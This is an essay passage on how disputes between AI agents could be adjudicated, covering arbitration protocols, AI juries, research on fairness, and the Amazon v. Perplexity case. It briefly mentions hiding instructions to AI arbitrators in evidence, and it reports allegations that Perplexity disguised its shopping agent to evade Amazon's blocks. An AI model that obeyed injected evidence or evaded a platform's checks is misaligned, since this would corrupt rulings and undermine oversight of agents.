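Hugging Face made its demands to OpenAI in public, and nobody could make OpenAI pay. Ordinary buyers with a complaint often do better. Card networks, marketplaces and domain-name panels settle large numbers of disputes every year. They can usually do so without a judge because they control something the losing side needs.

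### What existing adjudicators handle

The figures below come from different years and count different things, so they show only rough scale.

| Adjudicator | Volume | Typical time | Who carries out the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| County courts, England and Wales | More than 1.5 million claims a year | About 50 weeks for small claims that reached trial in early 2025 | Bailiffs, or orders against wages and bank accounts |
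| Card chargebacks, worldwide | About 260 million in 2025 | Weeks to a few months | Card networks, through the seller's bank |
| eBay's dispute system | About 60 million a year in the early 2010s | Days to weeks | eBay, which can refund buyers and suspend sellers |
| Domain-name panels of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | More than 6,000 cases a year | About two months | The registrar that manages the name |

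Most court claims never reach a trial, because the defendant pays, settles or fails to reply. Companies that sell faster alternatives tend to make courts look worse than they are. GenLayer's *Building Trust Infrastructure for The AI Age* puts the average court case at 344 days and the minimum cost at $100,000. The average is plausible for an American civil case, but the minimum can't be right, since small-claims courts charge modest fees and people can appear without a lawyer.

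A chargeback starts when a buyer tells his card-issuing bank that he did not authorise a payment or did not get what he paid for. The bank takes the money back from the seller's bank, which takes it from the seller. The seller can contest this with evidence, and if the two banks still disagree, the card network decides. The decision is easy to enforce because the money never leaves the card system.

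Agents will make purchases that are hard to fit into the categories banks use for chargebacks. In an example from PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), a buyer tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. He has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes within it. If the agent books a non-refundable hotel that he never wanted, he may have no ground for a chargeback, because the payment was authorised and the hotel is as described.

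The system for resolving domain-name disputes is a better model for disputes between strangers. Since 1999, anyone who registers a name ending in .com has had to accept the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP). To win a case, a trademark owner must show that the name is confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. At WIPO, the trademark owner pays $1,500 for a single panellist to decide on up to five names. The registrar locks the name during the case. If the trademark owner wins, the registrar waits ten business days and then transfers the name, unless the holder has gone to court.

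This works against a holder who is anonymous, lives abroad or never answers, because the registrar can act without the holder. But it covers only one kind of wrong, and the panel cannot award damages. If a stranger had flooded the manufacturer from a web address that imitated the supplier's, the supplier could probably win that address in about two months, but the manufacturer would still have lost its money.

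### What a claim over an agent's act needs

Suppose the flood lasted three hours and cost the manufacturer $9,000. To recover the money, the manufacturer has to identify the agent and its principal, prove what happened, point to a rule that makes the principal liable, and find assets to collect from.

Identifying who is responsible for an agent is hard. Blycha, Myint and colleagues point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. A stolen login is also poor evidence of ownership, and the machine's owner may be innocent, like Modal's customer in the Hugging Face case.

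Adjudication also requires a trustworthy log. Designers often use a hash chain, in which every entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. An unbroken chain shows that nobody has altered the log since its entries were made, but the entries may have been false or incomplete when the software wrote them. Logs from both sides are better evidence than a log from one, particularly if each message carries the sender's signature.

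The manufacturer also needs a rule of liability. California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, keeps anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system, including OpenAI, from blaming the AI. The manufacturer would still have to prove that somebody was careless or broke a contract. Srinivasan (2026) thinks the law assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, and urges lawmakers to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring records that make an agent's acts traceable.

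Elsewhere the rules are less settled. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new regulation to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt existing American law covers agents that go rogue. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Just Security), finds the remaining gaps especially serious for AI model developers. A developer may have trained the model that caused the harm without choosing the agent's task, its tools or the systems it could reach.

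The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to get evidence and prove causation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed European Parliament member Brando Benifei about the gaps this left and the case for trying again. A revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. But it compensates people, not companies, so it would not help the manufacturer.

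A lawsuit that the State of California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 may soon clarify the American position. It concerns a series of alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face intrusion. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. California should have less trouble with standing than the non-profit that sued in September, because a state can sue on behalf of the public.

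Finally, winning a claim helps the manufacturer only if the other side can pay. A large supplier has a bank account and probably insurance, but an agent's operator may have neither.

### Registering agents and their owners

Blycha and colleagues propose a public registry to solve the identity problem. Each AI system would have an entry tied to at least one legal person, and machine-readable rules on what the system may do. Software would check those rules before each act, and cancelling the entry would end the agent's authority. Organisations would deal only with registered agents.

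Research ICT Africa's *Who is responsible for agentic AI?* recommends a simpler measure, "trace codes" for tracking failures that hit many systems at once. These could be useful when thousands of copies of one agent make the same mistake and each victim sees only their own loss. The paper also recommends making service providers liable, since they are often best placed to pay.

Registration should work well for honest firms, which have little reason to hide. Criminals will not register, so its usefulness against them depends on how many websites and marketplaces refuse unregistered agents. Such refusals would also shut out hobbyists and small firms if registering were expensive. Blycha and colleagues list empirical testing of their design among the open questions.

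### Recording what the agents agreed

The Legal Context Protocol (LCP), an open standard launched on 24 June 2026, covers disputes over the terms of a deal. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), the largest private provider of arbitration and mediation, runs it with a software company, Integra Ledger.

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes how an agent checks the terms of a deal before committing to it. The agent downloads the terms and computes their fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. It then compares this with the fingerprint the seller quoted. If they match and the terms are acceptable, the agent pays, and the fingerprint goes into the payment record. Each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the seller later changes its copy to allow ten days for delivery instead of five, that copy will no longer match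 the recorded fingerprint.

The terms can also name the governing law and the forum for disputes. LCP does not decide disputes or collect money. The AAA says the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable" but makes it provable. If the terms choose arbitration, the winner can ask a court to enforce the award. A fingerprint cannot show that the agent had its principal's permission to accept the terms.

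PYMNTS reported in September that the standard holds riskier choices until a person approves them, while the AAA describes it as an audit trail that never blocks a deal. The pause presumably happens inside the buyer's agent, before it commits to a deal.

*AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (Cejvan, 2026) lists 17 founding contributors besides the two stewards, including Google, IBM and Wayfair. Their support makes adoption more likely, but it doesn't show that anyone has used an LCP record to win a case. The AAA would gain from a standard that sends disputes to arbitrators. In October, A-Comm Technologies (2026) announced a consortium for a rival evidence protocol.

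### Two drafts for filing a dispute

Two companies have published drafts on how to bring a dispute. Both posted them on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet but lets anyone post a draft.

*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) describes a system in which agents file claims themselves. In its sample case, an agent claims $5,000 because a service took longer than 200 milliseconds to respond. The claimant's agent sends the claim, the contract and its logs to a dispute service, which notifies the other agent. If that agent does not reply in time, the service may rule against it by default. Otherwise both sides submit evidence, and a panel of people, AI systems or both issues an award in one format for machines and another for people. The award can name a smart contract that will make the payment.

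Each filing names the organisation behind the agent, so the agent acts more like a lawyer than a party. Kotecha works for Consulate, and the draft calls that company's service the first to use ADP. The draft expired in April 2026. Its sample directory entry for an AI arbitrator lists 15,420 completed cases and a fairness score of 0.91, but these values are made up to show the format.

Stone (2026) takes the opposite view of standing in *ADRP* (Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol). Under the protocol, an agent may only flag a problem, and its principal decides whether to file. When the principal puts the agent to work, it signs a mandate that names the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees. A third party or a program holds the payment in escrow until the dispute is over.

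If the buyer's agent flags a fault in a $200 job, the buyer has 72 hours to file a dispute and pays a 10% fee, or $20. Software picks AI arbitrators at random from an approved pool, and anyone can check the selection afterwards. The arbitrators have 4 hours to rule. The loser then has 12 hours to appeal to a panel of five, four of whom must agree. Deals above $1,000 go to human arbitrators, who have 24 hours. Once the dispute is settled, the escrow account pays the winner.

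A buyer gets the fee back if he wins and forfeits all of it if he loses a frivolous claim. Filing therefore pays when his chance of winning is better than about 9% (20 / 220). That threshold is far lower than the 60% chance victims needed in the court in Ng and Shen's simulated market. But the calculation leaves out the principal's time. On a $10 job, ten minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour would cost as much as the job.

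Stone's draft is inconsistent about what happens if the arbitrators miss their deadline. In one table, the buyer gets a refund, but the text recommends keeping the money in escrow and appointing new arbitrators. The text is right, because otherwise a dishonest buyer could get his money back by overloading the arbitrators. Stone's company, SwarmSync.AI, also chooses the arbitrators in the first version. The draft is an individual submission, and no IETF group has adopted it.

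### Why proof of delivery does not settle the dispute

Stone's most useful contribution is to separate disputes a program can decide from disputes that need judgement. A program can check whether a signature is valid, whether somebody has altered a log, or whether an agent acted after its authority expired, but it generally cannot assess the quality of the work.

Suppose one agent hires another to translate a 40-page safety manual into German. The log proves that the translator sent a file at 10:02, and a program confirms that the file has 40 pages and is in German. But the translator has dropped the word "not" from a warning about opening a valve, so the buyer did not get what it needed. More cryptography would not help, because nobody disputes what the translator sent.

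According to Stone, about 40% of cases on Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, are about an ambiguous specification rather than whether somebody acted. He also reports that Upwork, Stripe Connect and eBay settle between 60% and 95% of their disputes automatically. He cites no detailed data for either claim, but both fit the example.

His remedy is to write tests of acceptable work into the order. A test can look for a pattern of text, check the structure of a file, run an agreed program on the result, or call for human review. The parties then argue about what is acceptable before the work starts, when that is easier. But the tests also give sellers a new way to cheat, by aiming only to pass them. The draft is unclear about how to handle this. It lists work that is "formally compliant but unfit" as a matter for arbitration, but it also resolves a dispute automatically when every test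 passes.

### Escrow with staked jurors

Kleros puts such questions to jurors who deposit tokens, and its software is more likely to select those who deposit more. After the vote, jurors in the majority earn a fee and share part of the deposits of those in the minority. The verdict then releases the escrowed money. Any two parties can use Kleros if they agreed to it in their contract.

In theory, a juror who doesn't know how the others will vote will expect them to vote for the truth. But jurors are rewarded for agreeing with the majority, so a juror who notices something the others will miss does better by ignoring it. A large holder can also sway the result. In March 2025, token holders voting on UMA, a similar service, wrongly ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. One holder reportedly cast a quarter of the votes. About $7 million in bets on the website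 Polymarket depended on the ruling, and Polymarket gave no refunds.

People have used these systems for real disputes. In a Mexican lease dispute, a human arbitrator wrote the verdict of Kleros jurors into his award, which a judge enforced in 2021. Stone leaves staked jurors out of his first version, pending legal review of whether the stakes count as securities and whether one person could pose as many jurors.

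### The Internet Court

On 10 July 2026, 27 companies launched the Internet Court, an open standard, led by GenLayer's foundation, that replaces human jurors with AI models. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reports that the standard links existing tools for identity, contracts, escrow and payment, and includes Kleros and UMA among its options for resolving disputes. The article discloses a commercial tie to a company it covers.

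The two agents first agree on a statement, guidelines for judging it, and what evidence counts. If both later report the same result, the contract settles at once. If they disagree, each submits evidence, and five AI jurors answer a single yes-or-no question, such as whether a shipment cleared customs before the deadline. The jurors can also find the evidence inconclusive. According to InternetCourt's code repository, the program that holds the money then receives the verdict. Unchained's *How GenLayer is building a court system for disputes between AI agents* reports that a contested case can go to as many as 1,500 AI validators and still end within minutes.

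Adding jurors improves accuracy only if they make different mistakes. If each of five jurors is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. If all five err on the same cases, the majority is right only 80% of the time, and 1,500 such jurors would do no better. GenLayer uses several language models for this reason, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so their errors are probably not independent.

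The word "court" is misleading for now because GenLayer's foundation did not confirm that rulings would be binding or say how they would take effect, and COIN360 found no legal jurisdiction behind them. Early use was low. Heurist's March listing, *internetcourt* (2026), showed four installs of a test-network version.

| Mechanism | Who can bring a claim | Who decides | How the result takes effect | Use so far |
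|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCP | Whoever the chosen law allows, normally principals | The forum named in the terms | Through that forum and the courts | Launched with 17 contributors |
| ADP | Agents, on behalf of named organisations | People, AI systems or both | Voluntary payment, a smart contract or a court | One firm's service |
| ADRP | Principals only | AI arbitrators up to $1,000, people above that | Release of escrow | Individual draft |
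| Kleros | Parties to the contract | Staked human jurors | Release of escrow | Real cases, including one that a court enforced |
| Internet Court | Agents that made the agreement | AI jurors | Release of escrow, with no confirmed legal force | Test network in March 2026, launch in July |

All five need an agreement made before the dispute, so they suit the agent that paid for a translation much better than the manufacturer that a stranger flooded.

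### How well AI systems judge

Posner and Saran have twice compared AI models with human judges by giving them the same cases. *Judge AI* (2025) used GPT-4o to repeat an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided an invented war-crimes appeal. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the lower court. The judges were influenced by sympathy but not by precedent, whereas GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used a case about which state's law governed a car accident. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while human judges did so 52% of the time.

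In routine commercial claims, the parties mostly want rules applied consistently. The result is less reassuring where the rule produces an unjust outcome, since some of the judges may have departed from the rule on purpose. Both experiments also started from settled facts, whereas much of the work in a dispute between agents is deciding whose logs to believe.

Judging the quality of work is closer to the translation problem. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked models to pick the better of two answers to a question. GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time when neither called a tie, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (81%). But when the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and two weaker models did so in fewer than half.

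Those models are long out of date and newer ones judge better, but the test is still worth running on any AI arbitrator. The arbitrator can hear each case twice, with the parties in reverse order, at almost no extra cost, and send it to a person if the verdict changes. Other researchers have found that models tend to favour text they wrote. An arbitrator built on the same model as the seller's agent might therefore favour the seller's work, so the parties should know which model is judging them. Some people will also try to win by hiding instructions to the AI arbitrator in their evidence.

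In November 2025, the AAA introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no hearing. A human arbitrator reviews each draft award before signing it. This limits the damage from a bad verdict, but it also means that the AAA can issue these awards only as fast as people can review them.

### The case for mediation

A mediator helps the parties reach their own settlement and cannot impose one. JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents*, written after the Hugging Face intrusion, argues that mediation suits such disputes better than litigation. JAMS sells mediation, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

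It argues that a lawsuit addresses past harm and ends in damages, while the more urgent task is to prevent the next incident. In joint sessions with neutral experts, the two companies could establish what happened without publishing their secrets. They could then sign binding commitments on how to test models, how quickly to warn each other, and how defenders can get access to capable AI tools during an attack. Hugging Face needed such access when commercial models refused to analyse the attack code.

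Mediation could let two companies settle quietly and leave everyone else uninformed. JAMS accepts that it cannot replace forensic investigations, compulsory reports to regulators, or the rights of people who did not take part. Modal's customer would be one of those people. Mediation also requires two willing parties who know each other's identity, so Blue Security could not have mediated with its spammers. It would suit disputes between OpenAI and Hugging Face, or between the manufacturer and a supplier with a faulty agent.

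### Can a court reach an agent at all?

*The Agent Economy* argues for blockchain enforcement partly on the grounds that agents "cannot be sued in court" and that nobody can imprison or meaningfully fine them. GenLayer likewise argues that AI agents cannot use courts.

Both claims are true of the agent, but they matter little because courts deal with its principal. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California let a claim proceed on the theory that Workday, whose software screened job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent.

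Contract law is no obstacle either. American statutes on electronic transactions already recognise contracts formed by two programs, even if no person reviewed the terms. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises a paper by Bridget McCormack, then the AAA's president, and the law professor David Hoffman. They expect courts to apply existing doctrines to agents' deals whether or not those doctrines fit well, with costly and unpredictable results. They criticise the likely quality of the rulings but accept that courts have the power to make them.

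The claim is stronger for the agents that *The Agent Economy* proposes, which would issue their own identities, hold their own money and have no human sponsor. Blycha and colleagues also worry about unregistered agents that copy themselves. A court could still order an exchange to freeze such an agent's funds or a cloud company to stop hosting it. But if the agent ran on hijacked machines and kept its money where no company could freeze it, there would be nobody to carry out the order.

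### Where capacity runs out

If software can settle most cases, volume alone is not the main obstacle. Suppose agents on a marketplace make a million deals a day and one in a thousand leads to a dispute. If software settles 95% of the disputes, as the best figure Stone cites would imply, people have to decide 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year, roughly three times WIPO's domain-name caseload. If software settles only 60%, people have to decide 146,000 a year. A marketplace therefore gains more from clear specifications than from extra arbitrators.

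Some disputes can be prevented. In *Sources of Inter-Agent Conflicts and Approaches to Conflict Resolution in Network Management*, Janz, Camacho and colleagues (2026) study agents that run telephone and data networks. They consider central arbitration dependable but think it "does not scale to many agents with conflicting preferences". If one agent is told to keep a mobile cell below 5 megabits a second and another to keep it above 8, a program can spot the contradiction before either acts. Other conflicts appear only in operation, as when one agent tilts an antenna to improve coverage and another's power-saving measure cancels the benefit. Janz and colleagues suggest testing such actions first on a simulated copy of the network.

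Anonymous operators are a harder problem. A court can act against a machine before learning who owns it, as Microsoft's lawsuits against botnets showed, but it cannot make an unidentified owner pay damages. Open-weight models make this worse because anyone can download them and run them on their own computer, where the developer has no account records and cannot shut the model down.

Foreign defendants are easier to reach if they have agreed to arbitrate. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention, a treaty under which their courts enforce one another's arbitration awards. But a stranger who attacks has made no such agreement. The UDRP avoids this problem by requiring everyone who registers a domain name to accept its rules. Cloud companies could similarly require anyone who rents a server for an agent to accept arbitration and post a deposit. This would not cover agents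 on home computers, and cloud companies might hesitate for fear of losing customers to rivals with laxer terms.

Forums that must decide each case individually may be unable to handle very small claims. An agent might pay a tenth of a cent for one answer from another company's model, and ADRP's minimum filing fee of $1 is a thousand times that. The advisory notes in Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* acknowledge that resolving disputes afterwards is uneconomic for large numbers of small deals, and suggest checking the work before payment or keeping lists of sellers to avoid. A buyer that received a million bad answers has lost $1,000, which is worth claiming if a single case can cover them all, but one that received ten has lost a cent and would sensibly just stop buying from that seller.

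## Legitimacy: whose rulings people accept

A fast, accurate adjudicator can still fail if it lacks legitimacy, because the losers do not treat its rulings as binding. Gentlemen kept duelling for generations although the law forbade it, because they did not accept that a court could settle a matter of honour.

Principals and agents accept rulings in different senses. A firm that loses a claim can pay, appeal, leave the marketplace or retaliate, and its managers' opinion of the judge affects which it chooses. An agent obeys a ruling if its principal built it to, or if a platform has cut off its access. The agent's agreement means little without the principal's. The copies of Mythos 5 that settled their fight with a contest all accepted the result, but their users had no say in it.

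Escrow makes the loser's opinion less important, because the winner gets the money whether or not the loser accepts the ruling. But a firm that considers the ruling unfair can still take its business elsewhere or look for another way to retaliate.

### Why losers accept a ruling

The psychologist Tom Tyler gave the best-known answer in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents in 1984 and about half of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering, how likely they thought they were to get caught, and whether they felt obliged to obey the police and courts. People who felt obliged reported breaking fewer laws, even after Tyler allowed for their fear of punishment. People who had dealt with the police or a court based their opinions of the authorities more on whether the procedure had seemed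 fair than on whether the outcome had favored them. It seemed fair when they could tell their side to an official who appeared neutral and treated them with respect.

Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested whether being heard makes a procedure seem fairer. An experimenter set students a target for a task. Some could comment before he chose the target, some only after he had announced it, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but even those who commented too late to change the target rated it fairer than those who never commented. People seem to value a hearing for its own sake. An adjudicator could exploit this by holding hearings and ignoring what people say in them.

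Tyler's survey cannot prove that fair treatment causes obedience, since law-abiding people may simply think better of courts. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep made this objection in 2017. Field trials have given mixed results. In Queensland, drivers stopped for breath tests thought better of the police when officers followed a script written to be fair and polite. When researchers tried a similar approach in Scotland, drivers became slightly less satisfied.

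Fair procedure probably helps, but a marketplace should not expect a courteous notice to make a supplier pay $9,000. Tyler also studied individuals, whereas a company's managers may decide whether to fight a ruling based on the cost and their lawyers' view of the chance of winning, regardless of whether they think the ruling is fair.

### Would people accept a machine as judge?

Several of the new dispute protocols rely on AI arbitrators, so it matters whether people consider a machine's ruling fair. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked 1,710 Americans to read about a man seeking a ruling. In one version, he buys a $2,500 camera online and finds what he thinks is a smudge on the lens. The retailer refuses a refund, and its terms send the dispute to arbitration. In the other versions, he asks a court for bail or a lighter sentence.

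John always loses. Some participants read that a human had made the decision, and others read that an algorithm had. All of them read that the decision-maker was highly competent, then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The averages in the table are calculated from the study's regression results.

| Case | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for a camera | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.35 |
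| Bail | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.41 |
| Prison sentence | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.56 |

The overall gap was 0.47 points, and the differences between the three gaps could be due to chance. The refund case, which is closest to a dispute between agents, got the lowest ratings whether a human or an algorithm decided it. Participants rated a human arbitrator who refused a refund as less fair than an algorithm that refused bail. The experiment was not designed to explain this. The retailer's terms had imposed the arbitration, which may have made it look rigged. Or participants may have felt that John deserved his money more than a man caught with four pounds of marijuana deserved bail.

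A second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, found a gap of 0.58. A hearing raised the ratings by 0.29, and a decision that John could follow step by step raised them by 0.30. These increases were about as large for the algorithm as for the human, and together they roughly equal the gap. Participants therefore considered an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human who offered neither, though they considered a human who offered both fairer still. For small claims, the realistic alternative to the algorithm may be a human who offers neither, because few arbitrators could afford to hold a hearing over a $200 job.

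Chen and colleagues estimate that doubts about the algorithm's accuracy account for 29% of the gap, doubts about its thoroughness for 27%, and the feeling that John had no chance to speak for only 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions, but they fit poorly with a common objection to machine judges. The Nation (2026) argued that such judges only compute and so cannot make people feel heard. If accuracy is the main worry, a machine with a good public record could overcome it. However, the participants only read about John, and someone who has just lost his own money because of a machine's ruling may feel differently.

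Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia collected their data in 2020 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, but later studies still find the gap. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two more experiments, with 7,651 people, that added a human who read an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. This closed the gap, even when the human barely examined the case. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated mixed decisions about as fair as human ones and purely automated decisions as less fair.

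Those results are convenient for anyone who runs an AI arbitrator, but they are also a little worrying. If people can't tell careful human review from a rubber stamp, a company can get an AI's rulings accepted just by having a person sign them. The 2026 paper calls this risk "human-washing". The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator has two protections against it. According to Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration*, both parties must agree to use it, and the human reviewer may revise or reject the draft award. The association could show that the review is real by publishing how often reviewers change a draft.

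American law gives arbitrators another reason to keep a human involved. Evans (2026) concludes in *The Silicon Arbiter* that the Federal Arbitration Act, as it stands, does not allow courts to enforce an award made by AI alone. If he is right, a purely automated tribunal can release money it already holds, but the winning parties would have trouble using the Act to collect anything more.

None of these experiments included a victim who strikes back without a judge. They can show which kind of adjudicator people prefer, but not whether people would prefer a machine judge to self-help.

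### Amazon v. Perplexity

Many disputes between agents will reach a platform before they reach a neutral judge, and the platform may have an interest in the result. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity began with technical blocking and then moved to court. Before Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop for its user, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store. Amazon says it detected Comet there in August 2025 and, according to Retail Insight Network, alleges that Perplexity then released new versions to avoid detection.

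The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a short label that identifies visiting software to a website. Comet's label did not show that an agent was at work. Amazon was still able to identify and block the agent at first, and the companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the label. Both had understandable motives. Amazon could not apply its rules to visitors it could not recognise, but it would have blocked an agent that identified itself. Developers have a reason to disguise their agents if a platform blocks every agent that identifies itself.

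Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It argued that a trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" was still unlawful, while Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats "bullying", as Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported. In March 2026 a federal judge in California, who had called the question close, ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's store. The appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), so we can't tell from this case whether Perplexity, which had disregarded Amazon's ban, would have obeyed a court order.

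On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. Smith (2026), writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, explained that the user, not Perplexity, enters Amazon's store. The agent sends pictures of the screen from the user's computer to Perplexity, which returns instructions, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading of the hacking law could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity break in.

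The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the agent might not find customers the best price and created security risks. Only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's. If Amazon had succeeded in blocking the agent, it would not have had to defend these claims to anyone.

The ruling was narrow. Smith left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

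Ten days later, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, and told users in a notice that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves relied on contract law instead of hacking law. The lawsuit returned to the lower court.

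Amazon clearly disagreed with the Ninth Circuit, but it responded with remedies the judges had left open. Legitimacy requires only that the loser treat the ruling as binding, even if it still thinks the judge was wrong.

### Can a platform judge its own disputes?

Supporters of platform rule can argue that Amazon's customers consented to its conditions, as members of a club accept its rules. Platforms also act quickly. Amazon began blocking Muse in a single evening, but it waited four months for the order against Perplexity and lost it five months later. Platforms can also exclude an offender without help from a sheriff or a bank.

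The consent is weaker than it looks. A shopper who clicks through a long page of conditions has legally agreed to them, probably without reading them, and the firm that built his agent may not have agreed to anything. Consent also means more when people can leave, as a shopper can by buying a kettle elsewhere. A merchant that makes most of its sales on Amazon cannot easily move. Iceland's farmers had the same problem once a few families held most of the chieftaincies.

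Amazon's position in the Muse dispute is even more awkward. It wrote the rule, decided that Meta had broken it, and enforced the decision. It also launched its own agentic products in 2025, so it may gain when rival agents stay out. Its complaint that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages is as much a commercial objection as a concern for customers.

Amazon may still be right. It also says that Muse hides its identity and appears to capture customers' login details, though Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords. A neutral expert could probably settle whether Muse captures login details, but a platform that acts alone doesn't have to consult one. Meta has good reason to distrust Amazon's decision even if it was right.

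A court also gives outsiders a chance to speak. In Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), civil liberties groups warned that Amazon's reading of computer-crime law would discourage public-interest journalism and research. Trade associations for retailers and airlines also filed briefs. A Muse user who sees the notice on Amazon's site has no comparable chance to be heard.

### Outside review in the European Union

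The European Union has tried to keep online platforms' decisions fast while adding an independent check. Under the Digital Services Act, users can take disputes over removed posts or suspended accounts to a private body certified by a national regulator. The user pays little or nothing, and the platform usually bears most of the cost even if it wins. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the body's decision is not binding.

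According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes over content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Users are more likely to contest bad decisions, so platforms are not necessarily wrong half the time. Appeals Centre Europe, a body in Dublin, also made many of its early rulings by default because a platform had not supplied the disputed post. Still, the figure suggests that a second opinion is worthwhile.

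The bodies handle very few cases compared with the millions of moderation decisions that large platforms make every day. Many users have probably never heard of them, and have little reason to look for them when platforms may ignore their rulings. The bodies also have financial interests that could affect their rulings. They earn fees from cases and users choose where to file, so a body that often rules for users may attract more business. Appeals Centre Europe, which judges disputes with Meta, started with a grant from the Meta-funded trust behind the Oversight Board.

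A marketplace for agents could adopt the design and fix its main weakness by agreeing in advance to follow the outside body's rulings. Assigning cases at random among several approved bodies would remove their incentive to favor whoever files. The marketplace could still suspend an agent immediately and let the outside body decide whether the suspension should last.

### Self-help under the same test

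A counterstrike fails most of the tests that Tyler's respondents applied. The target has no chance to explain, and the person deciding has just lost money and is probably angry. The philosopher John Locke similarly argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people who judge their own cases favour themselves and their friends and punish others too harshly. Self-help also favours the strong, since a small firm may be unable to respond to a real wrong.

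Blocking is easier to defend, because it needs nobody's permission and the sender usually loses only one customer. But a block by a dominant platform is a serious penalty. Amazon's block on Muse is on the second rung of the ladder of self-help, like the manufacturer's filter, yet it closes one of the world's largest shops to every user of the agent. The more powerful the firm that blocks, the better its reasons should be, and the stronger the case for letting somebody else review them.

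Defenders of self-help reply that a captured authority is worse than none. Locke partly agreed. He thought people were better off without a government than under an absolute ruler who judged his own disputes, because no one could hold the ruler to account. He compared accepting such a ruler for the sake of safety to avoiding polecats and foxes but being content to be eaten by lions. The victims in the simulated town made a similar mistake when they kept taking their complaints to the cheating host, and their trust protected it.

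This reply is convincing against an adjudicator that people cannot leave, inspect or appeal against. It is a much weaker argument for counterstrikes, because the firms strong enough to defy a corrupt platform by force are seldom the ones that most need protection. Smaller firms would gain more from keeping their own copies of the logs and the right to block, and from having another marketplace to move to. Locke himself wanted known laws, an impartial judge, and rulers subject to the law like everyone else, rather than a return to people punishing one another.
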